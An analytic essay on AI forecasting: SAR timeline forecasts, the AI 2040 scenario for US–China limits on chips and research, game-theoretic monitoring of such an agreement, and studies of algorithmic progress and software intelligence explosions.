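The February date comes from discarding every simulated run in which AI had sped up progress by too much or too little. This makes sense if the model's equations are right and only its inputs were uncertain. But the model gave so little probability to what happened that its equations may be wrong, and the few remaining runs may match the present for the wrong reasons. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the SAR come later, because it implies that the speedup had been growing more slowly than in most of the remaining runs. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

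The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share data. The filtered runs depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and another method extends Anthropic's own graph. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check the number that moved the forecasts most. METR itself said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

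Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He thought many people were belatedly reacting to what AI companies had been reporting for months. If so, part of the November move corrects an earlier forecast that was too slow, rather than reflecting a sudden improvement in AI that autumn.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues against such forecasts using data from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam and METR could therefore both be right about the companies they studied. Data from Anthropic on how often AI completes its researchers' real tasks would help to show whether the acceleration there comes from AI that can do research, or whether more spending could also explain it.

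## AI 2040, a scenario in which governments limit hardware and research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The scenario covers the fourteen years to 2040, during which the United States and China agree to limit AI hardware and AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence until the world is ready, because it doesn't think anyone can prevent it. *AI 2040* also describes a world without the agreement, in which superintelligence arrives in 2030.

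Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The dates therefore show what limits on hardware and research might achieve if governments wanted them.

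### The path to 2040

| Date in the story | Hardware and research | Abilities and economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China agree to stop racing. After a temporary halt, companies train AI only in data centres that both sides can inspect. | – |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities at the same rate. | AI starts to take over white-collar work. |
| 2032 | Production of chips and robots may grow at most fourfold a year. The American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. | – |
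| 2033 | – | US output grows by just over 80% a year, and continues at that rate until 2039. |
| 2035 | Companies stop training more capable AI. | AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. |
| 2038 | Researchers can set an AI's goals by editing it directly. | – |
| 2040 | Development restarts. | Superintelligence arrives. |

The limit on hardware is loose. Fourfold growth is faster than the recent 2.6-fold rate, and the American cap for 2032 is 50 times the stock Dean forecast for the whole world at the end of 2027. At one kilowatt each, 5 billion H100s would draw 5,000 gigawatts, about 1.5 times the world's average electricity generation, so the scenario requires far more efficient chips and many new power stations. Companies still want to build faster, and they pay around $200,000 for a permit to make one robot. Regulators slow AI mainly by holding back training and research, so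 most of the remaining progress comes from additional computing.

World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. The American government pays its citizens a dividend that rises with the production of computing, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. For 340 million people, the 2035 dividend would total more than $500 trillion a year. Even after several years of 70% growth, that would be most or all of the country's output, so either the price adjustment matters a great deal or the figures are inconsistent. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, doubted that AI would spread through the economy so fast. Slower growth would not much change the case for an agreement, but companies could then hardly afford to quadruple their chip production every year.

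The agreement may also start too late. By November 2026, the group's forecasters thought AI might well match top human experts before 2028. If it does, AI will reach the level it has at the scenario's 2035 pause at least a year before governments sign the agreement.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Governments can order these factories to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They can trace older chips through sales records. Alexander reports AI 2040's estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. An interview summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the cost of the initial monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion and says monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

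Hidden chips also wear out. If their owners can't replace them, only 17% of their computing power remains after five years at GATE's rate of loss.

Algorithms don't wear out, and people can copy them without taking them from anyone. Researchers build on earlier algorithms, so ideas accumulate even when the number of researchers stays the same. Governments can't confiscate a published idea, but they can try to slow the discovery of new ones. In the scenario, they do this mainly through "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish their AI research, including their core algorithms. Better algorithms are now a company's main advantage over its competitors, so a company gains less from finding them if it has to share them. Publication also lets regulators and outside experts see what a new method does, and *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the main way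 the agreement's rules get decided.

Openness could also attract researchers to the field, because many scientists would rather publish a discovery than keep it secret. A commenter in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement reported that Dean had found this argument compelling when a podcast host raised it. Dean answered that regulation, more than transparency, would have to slow the research.

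Regulators would find that hard. Another commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a paper on training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics think the AI has also become more intelligent, but the standard tests don't show it. While the American regulator discusses this with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States copy the technique. The commenter guessed such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and was much more confident that governments could control chips, factories and manufacturing equipment.

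Governments could instead limit chips tightly while letting algorithms improve, the reverse of what the scenario describes. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says this would be easier to enforce. The table compares three cases, assuming that algorithms normally improve threefold a year.

| Policy | Chips after five years | Algorithms after five years | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow fourfold a year, algorithms stop improving | 1,000-fold | no change | 1,000-fold |
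| Chips grow fourfold a year, algorithms improve at half speed | 1,000-fold | 16-fold | 16,000-fold |
| Chips stay fixed, algorithms improve at normal speed | no change | 240-fold | 240-fold |

Effective compute grows most slowly when the number of chips is fixed, even if nobody restrains research. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than in the last row, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But anyone with hidden chips could use the better algorithms, whereas the additional chips in the first two cases are in buildings that inspectors can visit.

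### An efficient algorithm on modest hardware

Counting chips would no longer protect people from superintelligence if researchers discovered an algorithm that could produce it on a small number of chips. A participant in the forum discussion thought researchers would probably find such an algorithm, because they can communicate freely in the scenario. He wanted governments to restrict the teaching and publication of advanced AI research, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons. Only researchers with security clearances would have access to the research, and Chinese and American officials would work in each other's laboratories.

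Even ordinary progress in algorithms would be a problem if nobody slowed it. In a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the scenario, citing the authors' modelling, estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the agreement. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the project could use the improvements, they would make up for that shortage in just over three years.

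The forum replies dealt mostly with the proposed remedy, secrecy. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI system is safe. If both governments knew of an efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing, so keeping it from the public would not keep the agreement stable. One commenter said that the scenario already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and was open to stricter rules if enough politicians supported them. The points about secrecy are good reasons to prefer openness, but they don't make an efficient algorithm less likely.

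The reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* addresses the likelihood of sudden improvements that work with far less computing than the leading systems use. Such improvements have been rare, and people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The defender would worry more if the agreement greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries.

It probably does, at least after 2035. Alexander expects AI systems as capable as top human experts to spend tens of billions of researcher-years on making AI safe. Other AI systems would watch them, and the rules would forbid work on more capable AI. But researchers who understand neural networks well enough to edit their goals would probably also learn how to train them more efficiently. The record of human research is therefore a poor guide to those five years. The objection is weaker if most algorithmic gains appear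 only at large scale, as some evidence suggests.

The defender's cited best guess was about a 10% chance that a secret project builds AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes much weaker by then.

### The chips that remain if the agreement fails

Davidson made the best-known objection to letting the chip stock grow, comparing the additional chips to dry tinder. While the agreement holds, they serve customers and do permitted research, but if it fails, companies can quickly use them to develop more capable AI. After five years of fourfold annual growth, there would be about 1,000 times as many chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, in which case research at a given level of ability would go 32 times as fast as with the original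 stock. Davidson adds that a shortage of computing power might otherwise have prevented a rapid acceleration altogether. If so, the agreement would have created the danger it was meant to avoid.

AI 2040 proposes destroying the new chips if the agreement fails. Each country could hold switches that disable its rival's data centres. The United States could also build its data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's chips without attacking the other's territory. The cap on robots would make it harder to rebuild chip factories quickly.

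This might work in the first years. By the late 2030s, however, the same chips would be running much of both economies, and a government that destroyed its rival's chips could expect to lose its own. That risk gives both governments a strong reason to stay in the agreement, but it also makes the threat to destroy chips less believable. A government planning to leave would try to disable the switches first.

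Safety research is a better defence of the scenario, because people would learn more about how to control AI while the chips accumulate. A fast race in 2039 might be less dangerous than a slower one in 2030 if they had learned enough in between. The objection is most serious if the agreement fails early, since after two years there would be 16 times as many chips but little new knowledge.

One critic in the forum discussion wanted to destroy existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print their circuits. He estimated that if the agreement then failed, rebuilding all this and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years. Someone replied that this might be as good as the scenario's plan or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter far more, because nobody else would have any. In the scenario, 1.5% of today's chips would be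 only about 0.0015% of the world's total after five years of fourfold annual growth. A large legal stock therefore makes cheating less useful, but it also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Since the modelling gives a 50% chance of collapse and a 10% chance of successful cheating, the case for slower hardware growth looks stronger than the scenario suggests.

### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

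Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that chip growth can also weaken an agreement while both countries comply with it. He models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Computing power doubles every six months, the fourfold yearly growth that the scenario permits, and research capacity doubles every twelve months.

The follower's monthly progress is

own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

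The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, and δ is about 10.6% a month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader stops and the follower continues in secret, the gap narrows and there is less to learn, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. If the follower's own research advanced at a constant rate a, the time would be

T = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

where G is the gap at the start. But a grows with the number of chips, so a secret project that starts later in the pause catches up sooner.

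| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, in findings per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a game between the two governments. Each values a joint pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a secret advance that nobody answers at 3.2. Inspectors who detect a secret advance in time bring about the open race. If they make m findings a month on average and have w months, the chance that they find nothing is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

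e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. As w shrinks, m has to rise. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and a country will pay no more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can't exceed 0.056. The two conditions are compatible only while w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that 18.9 months into the pause.

By the end of the scenario's 60-month pause, Gan's equation gives a catch-up time of little more than a month, and monitoring would have to be about eleven times as intense as on the first day. The agreement lasts longer if monitoring costs half as much (until month 31.8) or if both countries must do the same safety research (until month 25.5). It lasts only until month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months.

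In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating even if most attempts would succeed. The minimum monitoring needed for deterrence has only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time, but that risk is enough to make cheating unprofitable. To raise the chance to 90%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month from the start, over three times the most they would pay for. Governments that fear a single successful breach more than those in Gan's model do would need much cheaper inspections.

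Gan's results raise a further problem for research transparency. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the initial catch-up time by 2.9 months, more than twice the effect of halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. Total transparency would speed up that learning and make the two countries more alike. When the countries are equal, he bases the time to respond on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if it is six months, the agreement can't start.

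Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates don't forecast when a real agreement would end. When he uses the scenario's risks, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so the follower has no reason to fear a response. The pause in his main example also begins when AI can automate coding, whereas the scenario's pause begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts, the highest level on his scale of abilities.

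The prediction that response time will shrink is more reliable than the dates, because it requires only that AI ability stays frozen while the stock of chips grows. Governments could respond by restarting development earlier, tightening inspections every year, or freezing the number of chips during the pause. Freezing the number of chips would remove the main cause of the shrinking response time, but it would also sacrifice much of the economic growth that AI 2040 relies on to keep the public and both governments in favour of the agreement.

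## Whether software progress depends on the growth of hardware

The policy comparison for *AI 2040* assumed that algorithms could keep improving threefold a year on a fixed number of chips. Any forecast that multiplies a hardware trend by a separate software trend makes a similar assumption. Researchers have begun to test it by examining where past software gains came from.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

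The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and count how much compute successive designs need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. They trained networks published between 2012 and 2019, mostly from open-source code, until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They then calculated the compute as

operations per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

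The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data and half as many operations in each. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

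In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, because retraining the models would have cost far more. They fitted scaling laws that also account for the date, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall 380-fold at the slow end of that interval and 17-million-fold at the fast end. They also found that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

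Later models usually have better algorithms and more compute, which makes it hard to tell the two effects apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimated the effect of compute separately. They began by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the formula can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a rescaled version of this method.

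They then described each model's capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, much as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did to isolate the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

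This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The two older Llama families imply a four- or fivefold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 implies about 20-fold. Using the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones gives a central estimate of ninefold.

| Study | What it measured | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 1.6 to 1.7, depending on how long AlexNet trained |
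| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, models up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |

The last estimate includes anything that raises benchmark scores for a given amount of training compute, such as better data or training a model to reason step by step. It implies that capability would keep rising by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing. That is a little over half of the 0.55 units a year that the most capable models gained.

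But the formula for C holds k constant, which implies that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that the proportion might be greater at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to check.

### Why some innovations save more on large models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined this with experiments on small language models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for text before the Transformer appeared in 2017. They also removed later improvements from a modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error.

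Most of the improvements individually saved less than half of the compute. Together, they reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, so the benefits partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for innovations they had not tested, including better training data, and reached a total of 76-fold. By comparison, the estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues for 2012 to 2023 amounts to about 22,000-fold.

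Accounting for the size of the training run removed most of this gap. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a high error level, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs. At the 2023 scale of about 10^22 FLOP, even an early version of the Transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage.

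A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two methods make equally large errors when trained with 10^15 FLOP. Each time compute grows tenfold, the avoidable part of the error falls by 17% with the old method and by 21% with the new one. In a scaling law, this corresponds to

old error ∝ C^(−0.08), new error ∝ C^(−0.10)

where C is now training compute. The table shows how much compute the old method needs to match the new one.

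| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP | none |
| 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10-fold |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100-fold |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP | 1,000-fold |

Researchers who tried the new method with 10^15 FLOP would think it useless. The saving then grows to a thousandfold without further invention, because training runs get larger.

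The Chinchilla study's advice on how much data to use also became more valuable with scale. It replaced a rule from 2020 that worked about as well for small models but wasted more and more compute on larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2023 the change saved 3.7-fold, although they don't know which companies had really followed the old rule. Innovations that save the same proportion at any scale added only 2.6-fold. The total is

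352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400-fold

which is still 6.5 times lower than the estimate from historical data. Better data and many small improvements could explain the rest, or the historical estimate may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for the correlation between training compute and measured efficiency could reduce it about tenfold.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The general finding is more robust than the figure, because the two innovations that depend on scale would still account for most of the gains, measured logarithmically, if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes were 25% larger or smaller than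 measured.

### What this means if hardware growth slows

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year. This growth comes entirely from larger training runs. The next table shows how the 63% rate changes if compute grows more slowly, assuming the same mathematical relationship holds. The table's 1.55-fold rate is how fast compute would grow each year if AI investment stopped rising as a share of world output.

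| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in the advantage | Growth in the advantage after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 63% | 11.5-fold |
| 2-fold | 27% | 3.3-fold |
| 1.55-fold | 16% | 2.1-fold |
| none | none | none |

A forecaster who treated the 63% as a software trend independent of hardware would predict an 11.5-fold gain in every row. If compute were fixed, none of that gain would occur.

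The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series of modern Transformers has a constant twofold advantage, so it shows no algorithmic progress. Both this calculation and the comparison with LSTMs are correct. But applying the growth rate from the LSTM comparison to a scaling law for Transformers counts some progress twice, because that law already includes the Transformer's better use of large amounts of compute. Many long-range theories use a threefold yearly gain, which is close to the result of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their data span the switch to Transformers, so some of that gain may be double-counted.

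But that can't explain all measured progress. The Llama models are Transformers, so the sixfold yearly gain that Ho, Denain and colleagues found doesn't come from replacing LSTMs. Some of it comes from training models to reason step by step, which by one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues is equivalent to ten times as much training compute. Their experiments cover innovations only up to 2023, so they don't show whether the benefits of reasoning also depend on scale.

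A shortage of chips could also prevent researchers from finding good ideas, because a method that looks useless in a small experiment may be valuable in a large one. Slower hardware growth would therefore probably slow software progress. The experiments don't show by how much, because nobody has run similar tests on the methods behind the newest models. They also don't show whether AI researchers could find enough new ideas to compensate.

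Scale also affects who benefits from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. A secret project with few chips would therefore gain less from published research than the large companies that produced it.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

AI companies have much better data on this question than outside researchers do. On 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI released some of its own. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which are the models before any further training in conversation or reasoning. Log-perplexity is

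−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is a geometric average. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

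The series helps separate progress in base models from progress in later training, because step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But OpenAI's models rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5 on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Most of the company's progress in those years therefore probably came from later training. Perplexity began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

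The series can't show how much progress came from hardware and how much from software. OpenAI attributes most of the rapid improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work, but it doesn't divide the larger part between research and compute. It could do so by training models of several sizes with an old recipe, as Meta did with Llama. This would show how far compute alone lowers perplexity, and the rest of the improvement would come from better algorithms and data.

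Even the total improvement in effective compute is unclear, because nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity a model could reach. Suppose the avoidable error is proportional to compute to the power −0.10, as with the new method in the earlier example. If the lowest possible log-perplexity is 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 17 times as much effective compute. If it is 0.6, the same improvement takes about 750 times as much.

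Some of the change may also come from the way OpenAI measured it. The company changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes that the series may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A base model may predict code better simply because it trained on more code. OpenAI considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

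Microsoft has since reported a value of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the value for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two values are comparable because both companies used the same test text and divided it into tokens in the same way. If both also published how much compute they used for training, outsiders could directly compare the efficiency of their methods.

### How chips affect which algorithms succeed

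Hardware also influences the kinds of algorithms researchers develop. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, even if other ideas are better.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but few took deep neural networks seriously until the 2010s. The ordinary processors of the time carried out instructions one after another and fetched data through a narrow channel, which made them very slow at the large multiplications that neural networks need. GPUs, though designed for graphics, could do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

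Specialised AI chips could now hold back ideas that don't suit them. Hooker describes capsule networks, which their inventors designed to overcome weaknesses in ordinary image-recognition networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, both of which work best on standard multiplications. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer to support algorithms that already have many users.

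Transformers may have benefited from the same kind of luck. An LSTM has to read a text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes better use of a GPU. Gundlach and colleagues count operations rather than time, so their 352-fold figure leaves out this advantage.

It is hard to say how much such lotteries have slowed progress, because nobody can rerun history with different chips, as Hooker acknowledges. But her examples weaken the case for treating hardware and software as separate trends. Transformers use GPUs much more efficiently than capsule networks do, and the record of algorithmic progress consists mostly of ideas that worked on the chips researchers had. A twenty-year forecast that extends this record assumes that the next important ideas will suit the same kind of chip, or that manufacturers will quickly develop chips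 that suit them.

### Designing chips and algorithms together

Engineers can try to avoid such mismatches by designing both at once. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, a roadmap by researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and AMD, aim for a 1,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of training and running AI within ten years. They are highly confident of a 100-fold gain in five years and moderately confident of 1,000-fold in six to ten. They divide the improvement into

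10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (chips and their use) × 5 (whole systems) = 1,000

One measure of efficiency is "intelligence per joule", meaning useful capability per unit of energy. This measure shifts attention from arithmetic to moving data, which now takes more energy than the calculations. Manufacturers can save energy by stacking memory on top of processors, and algorithm designers can save it by reusing data that is already near the processor.

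FlashAttention, a way of computing attention in a Transformer, is an example of the second approach. It saves time and energy by moving less data, without reducing the number of operations. A theory that measures chips in FLOP per dollar and algorithms in training FLOP would therefore not count this gain.

Some of the improvement doesn't require new inventions. Chen and colleagues report that AI systems in practice often use only 5 to 20% of their computing capacity, and they want large clusters to sustain at least 60%. At 60%, the same chips would do 3 to 12 times as much work. This makes the fivefold gain from whole systems plausible. But the 20-fold gain from chips also includes using the chips better, so the roadmap may count some of the same improvement twice.

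The roadmap's tenfold gain from algorithms and models over ten years equals only 26% a year, whereas a threefold yearly gain would multiply efficiency 59,000-fold over the same period. The roadmap's gains from chips and systems can't be meaningfully combined with the 59,000-fold figure, because the roadmap is about energy and covers running AI as well as training it.

Joint design is difficult mainly because algorithms change within months while chips take years to develop, so engineers have to design chips for AI models that don't exist yet. Chen and colleagues hope that AI tools will make chip design at least three times as fast. Their overall target will be hard to check because they don't specify a test for intelligence per joule, and because elsewhere they set a different ten-year goal of improving energy efficiency more than 100-fold.

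## Whether software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware

If the world stopped adding AI chips, human researchers would probably find better algorithms more slowly. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and better software would let the same chips run more of them. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this feedback could make AI progress faster and faster without added hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

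Their report, published by the research organisation Forethought, starts by assuming an AI system that can replace any remote worker in AI research and development. Soon after building it, a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Each improvement these AI researchers found would make them better or more numerous, but would also leave fewer easy discoveries.

Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to see what software could do alone, but they expect chips to keep improving, which would make an explosion more likely. The fixed-hardware case matters for policy because governments that monitor chips or limit training compute could miss progress that requires neither more chips nor larger training runs.

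### When progress speeds up

In Davidson's research equation, algorithmic efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to I × S^(−1/r). I is research input per year, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the amount of AI labour. I is then proportional to S, and

growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

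where k is a constant. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

After each doubling, AI supplies twice as much research per month. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. With r = 1.25, the next doubling needs 1.74 times as much research and takes 13% less time. With r = 0.77, it needs 2.46 times as much and takes 23% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

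| Improvement in algorithms | Time needed if r = 1.25 | Time needed if r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 3 months |
| 32-fold | 12 months | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 17 months | 7.5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 22 months | 67 years |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 23 months, so some physical limit has to end the acceleration before then. In the second case, AI still improves algorithms 32-fold in two years. The threefold yearly rate that many theories assume would give a ninefold improvement over the same period. But the sixth doubling takes more than eight months, which is slower than the assumed rate. Full automation can therefore cause a burst of fast progress that fades. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion.

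*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r. The last column below gives the result of the formula above for each estimate.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

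Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, so they think acceleration is likely. But estimates of r usually come from comparing software progress with growth in the number of researchers, who also had more and more chips for experiments over the same years. If the extra chips caused some of the progress, these estimates are too high for a world in which only research labour grows.

### Experiments need computing

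A million artificial researchers would still have to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson discuss this objection and a related one, that training each new generation of AI could take months. They answer that better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so both could get faster as software improves. This is right for experiments of a fixed difficulty. Better algorithms help less if researchers have to test each idea on a model as large as the best current one, because they would then use the saved computation to make the test models more capable.

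How much a fixed stock of hardware would limit software progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, estimated it from data on how the ratio of compute to researchers at four AI companies changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. An elasticity of 2 means that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use about 2% more of it per researcher.

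One of their specifications put the elasticity of substitution at about 2.6, which makes labour a good substitute for compute, while the other put it at about zero, which means that the two work only in fixed proportions. The table shows how much more research a company would do if AI multiplied its labour by 100 while its experiment compute stayed the same. It uses the CES function from Davidson's model with equal weights.

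| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| 2.6 | about 35-fold |
| 0.67, Davidson's best guess | 3.3-fold |
| 0 | none |

The first specification counts all research compute, which has grown enormously per researcher as its price has fallen. The second counts only the experiments a company could run near the size of the largest models. Those models have grown too, so a company with many more chips can't necessarily run many more such experiments. The estimates disagree because nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods show their value only at large scale, which supports the second specification, at least for major design changes.

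*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among its nine authors. It suggests that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either.

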